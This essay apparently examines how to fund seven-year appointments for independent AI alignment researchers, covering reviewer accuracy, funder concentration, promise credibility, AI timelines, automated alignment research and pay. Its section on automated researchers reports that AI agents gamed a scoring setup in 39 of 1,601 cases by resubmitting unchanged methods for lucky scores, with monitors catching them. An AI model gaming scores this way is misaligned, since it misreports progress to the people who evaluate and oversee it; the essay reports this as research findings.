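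Researchers often judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reproduced the model's original activity, and by how well the model still predicted text when they substituted the reproduction. An autoencoder can do well on both measures without being useful for any practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as finding spurious correlations and detecting poor-quality data. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

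Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training examples. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity, did better and needed little compute. The team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders for the time being. One of its researchers later explained that the team had based this decision on more than one experiment. Several other applications had also failed, technical problems had accumulated, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived.

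These results may not show that autoencoders fail by the standard of understanding, since a tool may reveal how a model works without beating a simple classifier. A test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is more damaging by that standard. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Artificial data may differ from the activity of a real model, and better autoencoders may appear. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* still considered it reasonable for people with a promising idea to pursue a more ambitious version.

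The post also notes that autoencoders had been the most fashionable method in their branch of interpretability for about a year and a half. A researcher on a twelve-month grant could have started and finished in that time and would probably have received an excellent review, whereas a seven-year term would have ended long after the doubts appeared. The case also supports the view that the field has a paradigm. Researchers proposed a tool, tested it against simpler ones and changed their plans when it performed worse. Some of the testers had worked on the tool themselves.

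### How often reviewers have to recognise a success

The two-term example shows how good the reviewers need to be. When the funder rewards only success in the second term, a researcher who stays with the known method can expect 0.50 rewarded successes. One who explores can expect 0.62, with 0.32 from the new method and 0.30 from returning to the known one after a failure.

Now suppose that reviewers always recognise a success of the known method, but recognise a success of the new one only with probability *s*. Exploring is better for the researcher when

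0.32*s* + 0.30 > 0.50,

which means that *s* has to exceed 0.625. If reviewers miss more than three in eight of the new method's successes, the researcher does better to play safe, even though the funder has ignored the first term entirely. If successes in both terms count, the new method adds 0.40 from the first term. The condition becomes 0.72*s* + 0.30 > 1.00, and reviewers have to recognise about 97 percent of the new method's successes.

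More generous reviewers would not solve the problem. Suppose they approved 60 percent of all work with new methods, whether or not it had succeeded. A researcher whose new method had failed would then have a 60 percent chance of approval if they continued with it and only a 50 percent chance if they returned to the known method, so the funder would be paying people to persist with failures. Reviewers have to distinguish success from failure, and in this example they also have to recognise well over half of the successes.

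Nobody has measured *s* for alignment research. The MIRI case is weak evidence that *s* could be low for theory. The reviewers were unimpressed by two papers that led to logical induction, which a highly regarded researcher later praised. However, only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed logical induction itself. The value of *s* is probably higher for work that others can test on current models.

### Mixed panels and minority votes

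A funder can draw its panel from several schools of thought, so that no single standard decides every case. Open Philanthropy's separate questions would help such a panel, because an empirical researcher can judge whether a theorist has made progress on the theorist's own problem separately from whether the problem matters. The funder can decide in advance how much weight to give each answer. Appointees could game a mixed panel by describing their work as a school of its own, whose only qualified judges are friends, so the funder should fix the list of schools before the term begins.

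A mixed panel that decides by majority may still reject work that only one school values. The alternative is to let a strong minority decide, and the nearest example is the 2017 grant to MIRI. A hypothetical panel of five reviewers who judge independently shows how the voting rule matters. Each reviewer has a 40% chance of recognising a new method's success and a 10% chance of mistaking a failure for a success.

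| Votes needed to renew | Successes that lead to renewal | Failures that lead to renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 32% | 1% |
| Two of five | 66% | 8% |
| One of five | 92% | 41% |

Under a majority rule, this panel recognises far fewer than the 62.5 percent of successes needed to make exploring worthwhile. If two votes are enough for renewal, it just passes that threshold and renews few failures. Letting any one member renew a term would be much more expensive. The improvement depends on the reviewers judging independently. If they all belong to one school and always vote alike, every rule recognises 40 percent of successes.

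A minority rule is also the easiest of these remedies to game, because an appointee needs only two allies and panel members can trade votes. Rules against voting for associates would catch the obvious cases. The program could also require supporters to publish their reasons under their own names, so that a bad argument would somewhat damage their reputations. The 2017 grant did not meet that condition. Some good reviewers would refuse to take part if they had to publish their reasons, since people in a small field may not want to criticise or praise a colleague's agenda in public.

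### Predictions, failures and replications

At the start of the term, an appointee could write down what they expect to have shown by the review and what would persuade them to abandon the idea, so that reviewers could compare these predictions with the results. Soares did something similar when he forecast the reviewers' verdicts. He was broadly right that most outside reviewers would be lukewarm, but he gave only a 10 percent chance to the favourable verdict that *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* received. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone found *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, but a reviewer found serious problems in its proofs, and MIRI issued a note of errata for the paper the same year.

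These forecasts were about what reviewers would think, which is easier to score than whether research will reduce risk. A critic of MIRI similarly once bet $1,000 at even odds on the outcome of Open Philanthropy's next review. Winning such a bet shows that someone understands the funder. For a renewal decision, the predictions should be about the research itself, such as whether a method will still work on models ten times larger.

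Researchers could easily game this by predicting things they already know. A funder can discourage it by asking a sceptic to put probabilities on the same predictions, and by giving credit only where the two sets of probabilities differ. If the appointee gives a result an 80 percent chance and the sceptic gives it 20 percent, the outcome is informative either way. But predictions can turn into a project plan. An appointee who has changed direction should be free to withdraw old predictions, with an explanation, and write new ones.

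Credit for a well-documented failure would encourage people to report what didn't work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that there were surprisingly few negative results about the practical value of sparse autoencoders, although they were already very popular. Smith and colleagues published their own negative results informally because they did not think them suited to a paper. Other researchers could still use those results to decide what to work on, but a review that counted only papers would have given the team no credit for them. MIRI's admission that its programme had failed was useful to other researchers in the same way.

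The danger is that researchers would collect easy failures by testing ideas that nobody expected to work and writing careful reports. Reviewers should ask whether informed people had believed beforehand that the idea had a fair chance, and whether the test was good enough to change their minds. Sparse autoencoders pass easily, since a leading team had made them a main goal. An obscure idea would need a prediction on record from someone other than its author.

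Replication by critics is harder for an appointee to game, because somebody else runs the test. The funder could pay a sceptic to repeat the appointee's main experiment against the strongest simple alternative. The sceptic may have a motive to cheat, for instance by setting up the appointee's method badly, so the two should agree on the test in advance and the sceptic's fee should not depend on the outcome. This works well for experiments on current models. Critics can also check proofs, as the reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* did. But they can't replicate a concept, so a funder that relied mainly on replication would gradually fill its posts with empirical researchers.

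### Waiting before judging

Some evidence of a work's value appears only with time, and no panel can supply it sooner. The forum LessWrong uses such evidence in its annual review, in which members return to posts from the previous calendar year, nominate the ones that still seem valuable, write assessments and vote. By then the posts are roughly one to two years old, so the first excitement has usually passed and people know whether they have used the ideas. The assessments are public, and authors can respond.

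However, the voters belong to the same forum that made the posts popular, and an author can still win votes by writing accessibly or having many friends. One proposal for getting more alignment researchers to take part was to give organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind a block of votes each. Individuals could then express an opinion without defending it publicly, but readers would learn what four organisations thought instead of what 20 people thought. A renewal panel could reasonably use a vote as evidence, but the vote would be a poor substitute for the panel.

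One or two years may also be too short a wait before judging research. A vote on sparse autoencoders at the height of their popularity would probably have favored them. With a seven-year appointment, the panel can wait longer to judge work from the early years, and can base its judgment partly on what other researchers later did with that work. For work from the last two years, the panel needs to ask a different question, such as whether it is a serious attempt at something uncertain.

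A funder could use the phase-out to extend the wait further. An appointee who failed the review would have two more years of support and could request a second review near the end if others had since confirmed or adopted the work. This would be hard to game because independent researchers would have to find the results useful. But a second review would help only appointees still in the field, and many would have spent those two years looking for another job.

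## What a seven-year promise is worth when funders are few

A funder's tolerance of failure changes what researchers do only if they believe the money will keep coming. Someone who expects support to stop in year three will plan for three years, whatever the funder has promised. Economists call a commitment credible when the people relying on it have good reason to expect the other side to honour it, even if breaking it becomes cheaper or more convenient.

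HHMI pays its Investigators from its own endowment, so it doesn't need a donor to approve each year's spending. An Investigator who fails a review can turn to NIH, and many hold NIH grants throughout their appointments, so losing the appointment doesn't have to end a scientific career. Most alignment funders spend what living donors choose to give, and no public agency supports alignment research on anything like NIH's scale.

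### Who pays for work outside the companies

Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals, keeps a tally of the main funders. The table uses the amounts in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026, with percentages calculated from the bulletin's totals.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected in 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
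| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Smaller funds | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |

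Many of these figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another. The figures cover all of AI safety, including policy, training and community projects, so the shares for independent alignment research could be quite different. They also leave out companies' own safety teams and most government spending. By a standard measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), the 2025 figures are equivalent to fewer than two funders of equal size, and the 2026 figures to about three.

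Coefficient Giving's own count, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is narrower. It puts technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

The field seems more concentrated when viewed by donor instead of by organisation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have supplied most of the money Coefficient has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors that year, but The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* says that outside donors had until then given mostly to global health. Moskovitz also supplied some of the money in another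 row, that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which used to advise a single donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In SFF's main 2026 round, Moskovitz put up $29 million of the $63 million it recommended.

Governments contribute much less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a total of £27 million, or about $36 million, for the Alignment Project it began in July 2025. Even if the institute spent all of that money in one year, the sum would equal only 2 percent of the table's total for 2026, and part of it comes from companies and charities. This comparison leaves out the salaries of researchers at government institutes and other public schemes, such as an American programme that offers universities about $1.5 million per award.

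The largest new funder of 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund's $250 million figure for it is an estimate based on the foundation's plans for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants or explained how to apply. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that supports people rather than specific projects.

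Much more money may follow from Anthropic's stock market debut. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that the co-founders' pledge is nonbinding and they have not specified when or where the money will go. The new money also may not bring many new decision-makers. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders of a grants database say they expect Coefficient, Longview and SFF to absorb much of it.

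### When funders withdrew

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, began making grants in early 2022 and quickly became a major funder of AI safety. The exchange went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

Participants in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 forum discussion, recalled that after FTX collapsed, some grantees never received the money it had promised. Others had been paid but were afraid to spend the money in case the bankruptcy process forced them to return it. By their account, other funders covered only part of the loss. FTX had also drawn new people into the field, so the next grant rounds elsewhere received far more applications than they could fund, and Open Philanthropy raised its standards. These recollections don't measure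 the total loss, but they suggest that a field with few funders cannot easily replace one of them.

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had plenty of money when it withdrew from several areas in 2024, for reasons other than how much good it expected the grants to do. Most of its AI safety funding continued, but one organisation that lost access to its money was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Two years later, Lightcone named Moskovitz as a tentative backer of its new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, with about $5 million for the first round, but a researcher without a salary could not have waited that long.

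Neither decision depended on whether the recipients' research had succeeded, so a promise to tolerate failure would not have protected them.

Smaller funders have changed course too. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Its recorded grants had already fallen from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million. In October, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher three days after announcing it, citing public statements it found objectionable. A seven-year contract would have to define what conduct can end it. Otherwise, the funder could use a conduct clause to drop a researcher whose work disappointed it.

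### The odds that a promise holds

Suppose a researcher depends on one funder, which has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in any given year. The chance that it pays for all seven years is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent. With a yearly risk of 5 percent, the chance rises to about 70 percent. Both yearly risks are invented, and nobody has enough history to estimate the real ones. SFF has existed only since 2019, about the length of one HHMI term, and several funders in the table are much younger.

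The earlier two-term example shows how doubt about the funder's promise affects the choice between a known method and a new one. The table gives the expected successes, assuming seven-year terms and no successes from a term the funder cuts short.

| Yearly risk of withdrawal | Chance that a term is completed | Playing safe | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
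| 5% | 70% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 48% | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The explorer gains mainly in the second term, which is the one most likely to disappear. Exploring is better only if the chance of completing a term exceeds

(*p* − *q*) / (*q*(*r* − *p*)),

where *p* is again the known method's chance of success, and *q* and *r* are the new method's chances at first and after a success. With the example's figures of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the threshold is 83 percent, which means a yearly risk below about 2.6 percent.

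A more promising method is worth exploring despite much more doubt. If *q* were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the threshold would fall to 37 percent, and exploring would be worthwhile even with the 10 percent risk. An unreliable funder will therefore still get some bold research, but will lose the ideas whose advantage over safe work is small or takes longest to appear.

### Depending on one funder's approval

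Even a reliable funder can do harm if it supports most of the posts, because its decision not to renew someone may end that person's career in independent research. Suppose an appointee fails a review, and each of five other funders has a 20 percent chance of taking them on. If the five judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 67 percent. If they always agree, it is 20 percent, and if they defer to the first funder, it is zero. A researcher rejected by all five could probably still get a job at an AI company, but the field would have one fewer independent researcher.

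Researchers who know this have a reason to please the funder. They may choose an agenda that its staff already like, or avoid criticising their judgement and the other people they fund. In the 2023 discussion, someone from FAR, an alignment nonprofit, wrote that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought it handled this power well, for instance by giving exit grants to organisations it stopped supporting, but still called the situation unhealthy. The Long-Term Future Fund would not have offered much independence, since commenters estimated that between 40 percent and two thirds of its money also came from Open Philanthropy. Even journalists who cover these funders can depend on them. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in the AI news site Transformer, discloses that Coefficient is the site's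 main funder.

FAR has since found more backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, for commitments FAR received in 2025. An organisation with staff to handle applications can find new backers more easily than a single researcher can.

The decisions also rest with few people. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, and that all the other funders in its tally have about 65 combined. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If renewals worked the same way, two people could decide whether an appointee stayed in the field.

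### What a large funder does well

Short approval chains make Coefficient fast. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its size lets it employ specialists who can expand a project quickly. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

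A large funder with few donors can also back work that most people would reject. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but without majority support. His organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago, when it seemed much stranger than it does now. A committee of cautious foundations might never have agreed to do so. A dominant funder has more to lose by breaking a promise, because nearly everyone it might want to appoint would hear about it.

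But a donor who can approve unusual work alone can also drop it alone, as Good Ventures did. Small funders sometimes find unusual work first. In August 2023, four people who make grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group that later merged with Resolution. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes this grant to raise money and deliberately picks successes, so it provides little evidence of how often small funders are right. It does show that the field's largest grant went partly to people whom small funders had backed first.

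Small funders could not easily offer long appointments themselves. A post at $300,000 a year would cost $2.1 million over seven years, more than half of what Manifund expects the Transformative AI Fund to give away in 2026. Most of the money would have to come from large funders. How quickly they decide would matter less, because choosing someone for seven years can reasonably take several months.

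### Paying in advance

The simplest way to make a promise credible is to pay for the whole term at the start. The funder would give the money to a separate charity that employs the researchers, and would have no right to take it back. Twenty posts at HHMI's rate of about $11 million each would cost $220 million. Coefficient, the largest funder, could afford this, since it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. If the charity earned 4 percent a year above inflation, it would need only about $10 million per post at the start.

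Funding the full term in advance would protect appointees if a donor lost interest, as Good Ventures did. It would offer less protection against a collapse like FTX's, because creditors can sometimes reclaim money that a bankrupt donor has already paid out. A charity that accepted shares would also need to sell them promptly, because a gift of AI company stock could lose much of its value before the appointees' terms ended.

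The separate body can also fail. The Meridian Institute originally administered a research fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. In 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then. A contract for seven-year posts should name a successor administrator other than the donor.

Donors may dislike paying in advance because they could not move the money to something better. Coefficient's recent large grants to established organisations cover two or three years. It could instead pay in advance for a guaranteed phase-out like HHMI's. Two years of support would cost about $3.1 million per post at HHMI's rate, less than 30 percent of the cost of the full term. If the donor withdrew, the appointee would still have two years to finish the work or find another post. Paying for these two years in advance would also make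 the full term more likely, since the donor would have to keep paying for only five years. If the donor had a 10 percent chance of withdrawing each year, the chance of seven years' support would rise from 48 to 59 percent. With a 5 percent chance of withdrawing, it would rise from 70 to 77 percent.

An exit grant left to the funder's discretion is worth less than a promised one of the same size, because a researcher cannot count on it when deciding what to attempt.

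### Several funders and one panel

Adding funders helps only if they agree to cover for each other. Suppose two funders each pay half of a salary, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of withdrawing every year. The chance that both last seven years is 23 percent, so the researcher is less likely to receive full pay than with one such funder, who would have a 48 percent chance of lasting. If each agrees to pay the whole salary when the other leaves, the researcher's chance of full pay rises to 73 percent, because only one funder has to last.

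Some funders instead make their support conditional on other funders' contributions. Tallinn's initial offer of $10 million to Lightcone Commons depended on others contributing $10 million. Such conditions can bring in new donors, but if they applied every year, one donor's withdrawal could lead to another's. Donors whose wealth comes from AI shares might also have to withdraw at the same time, so several of them would offer less protection than the same number of donors with unrelated sources of wealth.

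An independent panel could keep these donors out of decisions about individuals. Such arrangements can go wrong, as in SFF's 2026 round, its first with more than one funder. SFF's chief executive acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that SFF had not facilitated some grants its evaluators recommended. The donors should agree in advance to accept the panel's verdicts on appointments, except where payments would be illegal or misconduct is proven.

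A single panel would spread the financial risk across funders, but researchers would still depend on one group's judgement. If there were two panels with different members, each able to fill some of the posts, an appointee who failed one review could apply to the other. Two panels would also need twice as many reviewers, which is difficult when so few are neutral.

### Limits on company money

AI companies could pay for independent research that examines their own methods, but they might then influence it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the UK's Alignment Project, about 21 percent of the £27 million total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the funded research as a complement to the company's own, particularly when it explores theoretical ideas that might not fit a company's plans. OpenAI also promises that its money will not influence the existing selection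 process and will only let the programme fund more of the projects it has already vetted.

The timing supports that promise for the first round. Applicants had written their proposals, and reviewers had assessed many of them, before OpenAI added its grant to the pool. But later applicants will know who the backers are, and organisers who want OpenAI to contribute again have a reason not to annoy it. With seven-year appointments, this pressure would be strongest near the end of a term, when an appointee had criticised a company whose next payment the programme needed.

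Limiting any one company's share would reduce the pressure, provided the other backers could replace the money. If OpenAI provided 21 percent of the budget for 20 posts and then left, the programme would lose the funding for about four. It could avoid this by appointing only as many people as it could afford without company money, and spending the company money on extra staff or equipment. The limit should also apply to companies as a group. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the Alignment Project, so the companies' combined share must be above 21 percent, though no breakdown by funder is public.

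Deciding what counts as company money is harder. The Astralis Foundation refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. A programme with the same rule would turn away much of the new wealth from Anthropic, including gifts from people who want outsiders to check the company's work. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. They can no longer profit from it personally, but the money available for their philanthropy still depends partly on Anthropic's success.

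A workable rule would depend on what donors still own and control, not on where they made their money. Former employees who have sold their shares and have no say over appointments pose little risk. The OpenAI Foundation should face the same limit as OpenAI itself, because an appointee who found a serious flaw in OpenAI's safety methods could reduce the value of the foundation's assets.

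## Term length, pay, computing and host institution

An alignment appointment with HHMI's seven-year term that began in January 2027 would end in December 2033. If its effect took four to five years to show, as it did among HHMI's scientists, it would appear in 2031 or 2032. Some forecasters expect AI systems to have taken over much of the technical work by then, while others think this will take decades.

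### Forecasts for the years of the term

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Each had moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier over three months.

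In August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. It now used three methods, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates. A third forecaster on the team put the chance of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they will be too early if governments or companies slow it down.

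The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a much harder milestone, artificial general intelligence. It defines this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. These figures imply a chance of about 20 percent by 2039, and less by the end of 2033. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting, gave a median of 2047.

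Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since AI could replace programmers years before it replaces lawyers and managers. But the two groups also seem to disagree about the speed of progress, and one early result favours the faster view. Experts in the survey estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median estimate was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that measures this, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The experts probably underestimated progress in 2026, though this is weak evidence about 2050.

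A funder can't settle this disagreement, so it needs a term that makes sense both if automated coders arrive in 2028 and if people are still doing most alignment research in 2040.

### Whether seven years is too long

Someone who accepts the shorter forecasts could object to a seven-year term because they expect AI to do most of an appointee's work before 2033. Paying the appointee would then achieve little, and the funder would have reserved money for 2032 that it should have spent in 2028.

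The first premise is more plausible for some researchers than for others. An automated coder would write and run experiments, which take up much of an empirical researcher's week, but it might not be able to decide which experiments matter. It would take over less of the work of a theorist who spends little time coding. Replacing both would require a system as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, which the AI Futures Project treats as a separate, later milestone.

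The second premise assumes that a researcher whose old tasks have disappeared has no other useful work to do. Whether that is true depends on what AI research agents still need from people.

The third premise would be strong if money were very scarce, but twenty posts at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about 1 percent of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. Good researchers are probably scarcer than money. A funder worried about short timelines could also let appointees spend part of their later research budgets early, while keeping the money for their salaries in reserve.

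The main reply to this argument is that a fast-moving field makes long projects risky, but a long appointment doesn't tie a researcher to one project. The freedom to change projects is more useful when the field changes quickly. A five-year plan written in January 2027 would tie a researcher to the tools and questions of that month. An appointee working on sparse autoencoders could have dropped them as soon as the doubts appeared, without asking anyone.

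But freedom to change direction helps only researchers who can use it. The best person in the world at studying the models of 2026 may have no particular talent for the problems of 2031. Selectors for long-term appointments should therefore give weight to whether a candidate has already moved successfully from one research question to another.

Short timelines also weaken the incentive to take risks, however long the contract. In the two-term example, exploring was better only if each term had more than an 83 percent chance of running to its end. A researcher who expects an automated coder to make their work pointless faces much the same problem as one whose funder may withdraw. On the third forecaster's figures, there is a 20 to 40 percent chance that no automated coder will exist by the end of 2033. A researcher who accepts those figures would do better to play safe, or to pick new ideas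 that can succeed within two or three years.

### Seven years, three plus four, or a rolling term

A funder could divide the time differently. Under a three-plus-four scheme, the funder first reviews the appointee after three years and, if the review goes well, grants four more. Under a rolling term, the appointee starts with three years, and each December the funder adds another year or declines to. If it declines, the appointee has two years left, which serve as the phase-out.

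The table assumes a start in January 2027, a cost of $1 million a year, and a two-year phase-out in the first two schemes.

| Scheme | First decision | Decisions per person by the end of 2033 | Shortest possible support | Cost of that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years | End of 2033 | 1 | 9 years | $9 million |
| Three plus four | End of 2029 | 2 | 5 years | $5 million |
| Rolling three years | End of 2027 | 7 | 3 years | $3 million |

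The rolling term carries the least risk for the funder if a forecast is wrong. But it requires 140 decisions for 20 people, in a field with few neutral reviewers, and it brings back some of the pressure of annual grants. An appointee whose first year went badly would have reason to look for something publishable before the annual decision. The funder could reduce this pressure by adding each year automatically unless the appointee had stopped doing research, but then it would need a separate review of quality.

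According to Grantable's *Freeman Hrabowski Scholars Program*, HHMI appoints early-career scientists through this program for five years and renews them for another five after a successful progress evaluation, with up to $8.6 million over the ten years.

A review after three years would cover only about two and a half years of research, because the panel would need the written material by about the middle of 2029. HHMI's scientists were not yet publishing more than their controls at that stage, so the panel should ask only whether the appointee has started serious and uncertain work, which is mainly what HHMI's first panels asked.

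With that restriction, a three-year term followed by a four-year term suits most candidates better than a single seven-year term, because the funder gets one chance to respond if AI has transformed the work by 2029. The single term is better for someone with a long record of good choices, because the funder would learn little more about them in three years.

### What automated researchers can already do

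Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) tested how much alignment research the company's models can do. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader test run in August. The test covered ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and receive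 a score. The agents shared their findings and built on one another's code.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

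Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly reflects luck. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also have done better.

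An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Another part of the study is more relevant to whom to appoint. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. The agents had read the same literature in both cases and could abandon the human idea after a fair try. An opening suggestion therefore added little, but the result doesn't show whether a person who guided the work for months would add more.

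The agents' methods were also quite conventional. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in a separate behavioural test of power seeking and worse in one of sycophancy. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Monitors caught these attempts, but the agents did little to hide them.

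All of this concerns failures that someone had already identified and could measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive training on other tasks. They also cite an argument that automated research is more dangerous where people have to judge the results themselves, because they can miss errors.

### What remains for a person to judge

Agents like these make some appointees less valuable. A researcher whose main skill is improving scores on known benchmarks now competes with a system that costs $4 an hour. The advantage of human judgement may shrink further. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in "research taste", the ability to tell which research is worth doing, on tasks with checkable answers.

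For other appointees, the same agents make good judgement more valuable, because the agents can do much more work on each good question. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also name problems that their agents could not have worked on, such as failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A person who notices such a failure and finds a way to measure it can hand the rest to the agents, but if that person measures the wrong thing, the agents will just as easily produce many misleading results.

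Selectors could therefore look for candidates who identified a problem before others were measuring it. At renewal, reviewers should give less credit for a better score on an existing benchmark, since any appointee could get one for about a thousand dollars and some computing time. The case for giving theorists long appointments changes least, because their results are hard to score automatically, which also means the agents will help them less.

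### Pay

AI companies pay far more than independent grants do. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a job listing from March, offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year. An older Anthropic listing for an alignment post offered $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity, which suggests that pay has been rising. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), a listing from May, offered $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity, and another OpenAI listing for an alignment researcher offered $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity.

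Grantmakers have often offered new independent researchers about 70 percent of what they would expect to earn in industry. For someone who could get a job at the bottom of Anthropic's current salary range, that would be $245,000, more than twice the $100,000 stipend that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers assumed in late 2024. Many of the fund's grantees were early in their careers and could not have got such a job, but most of the people a funder would want to appoint for seven years could.

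An appointment doesn't have to match what AI companies pay. At a salary of $220,000, an appointee would give up at least $130,000 a year compared with Anthropic's range, or $910,000 over seven years, plus equity that could be worth much more. Some good researchers would accept this in return for security and freedom, and others with families or debts would not. A commenter on *Alignment Fellowship* pointed out that higher pay also brings in more applications for the funder to read.

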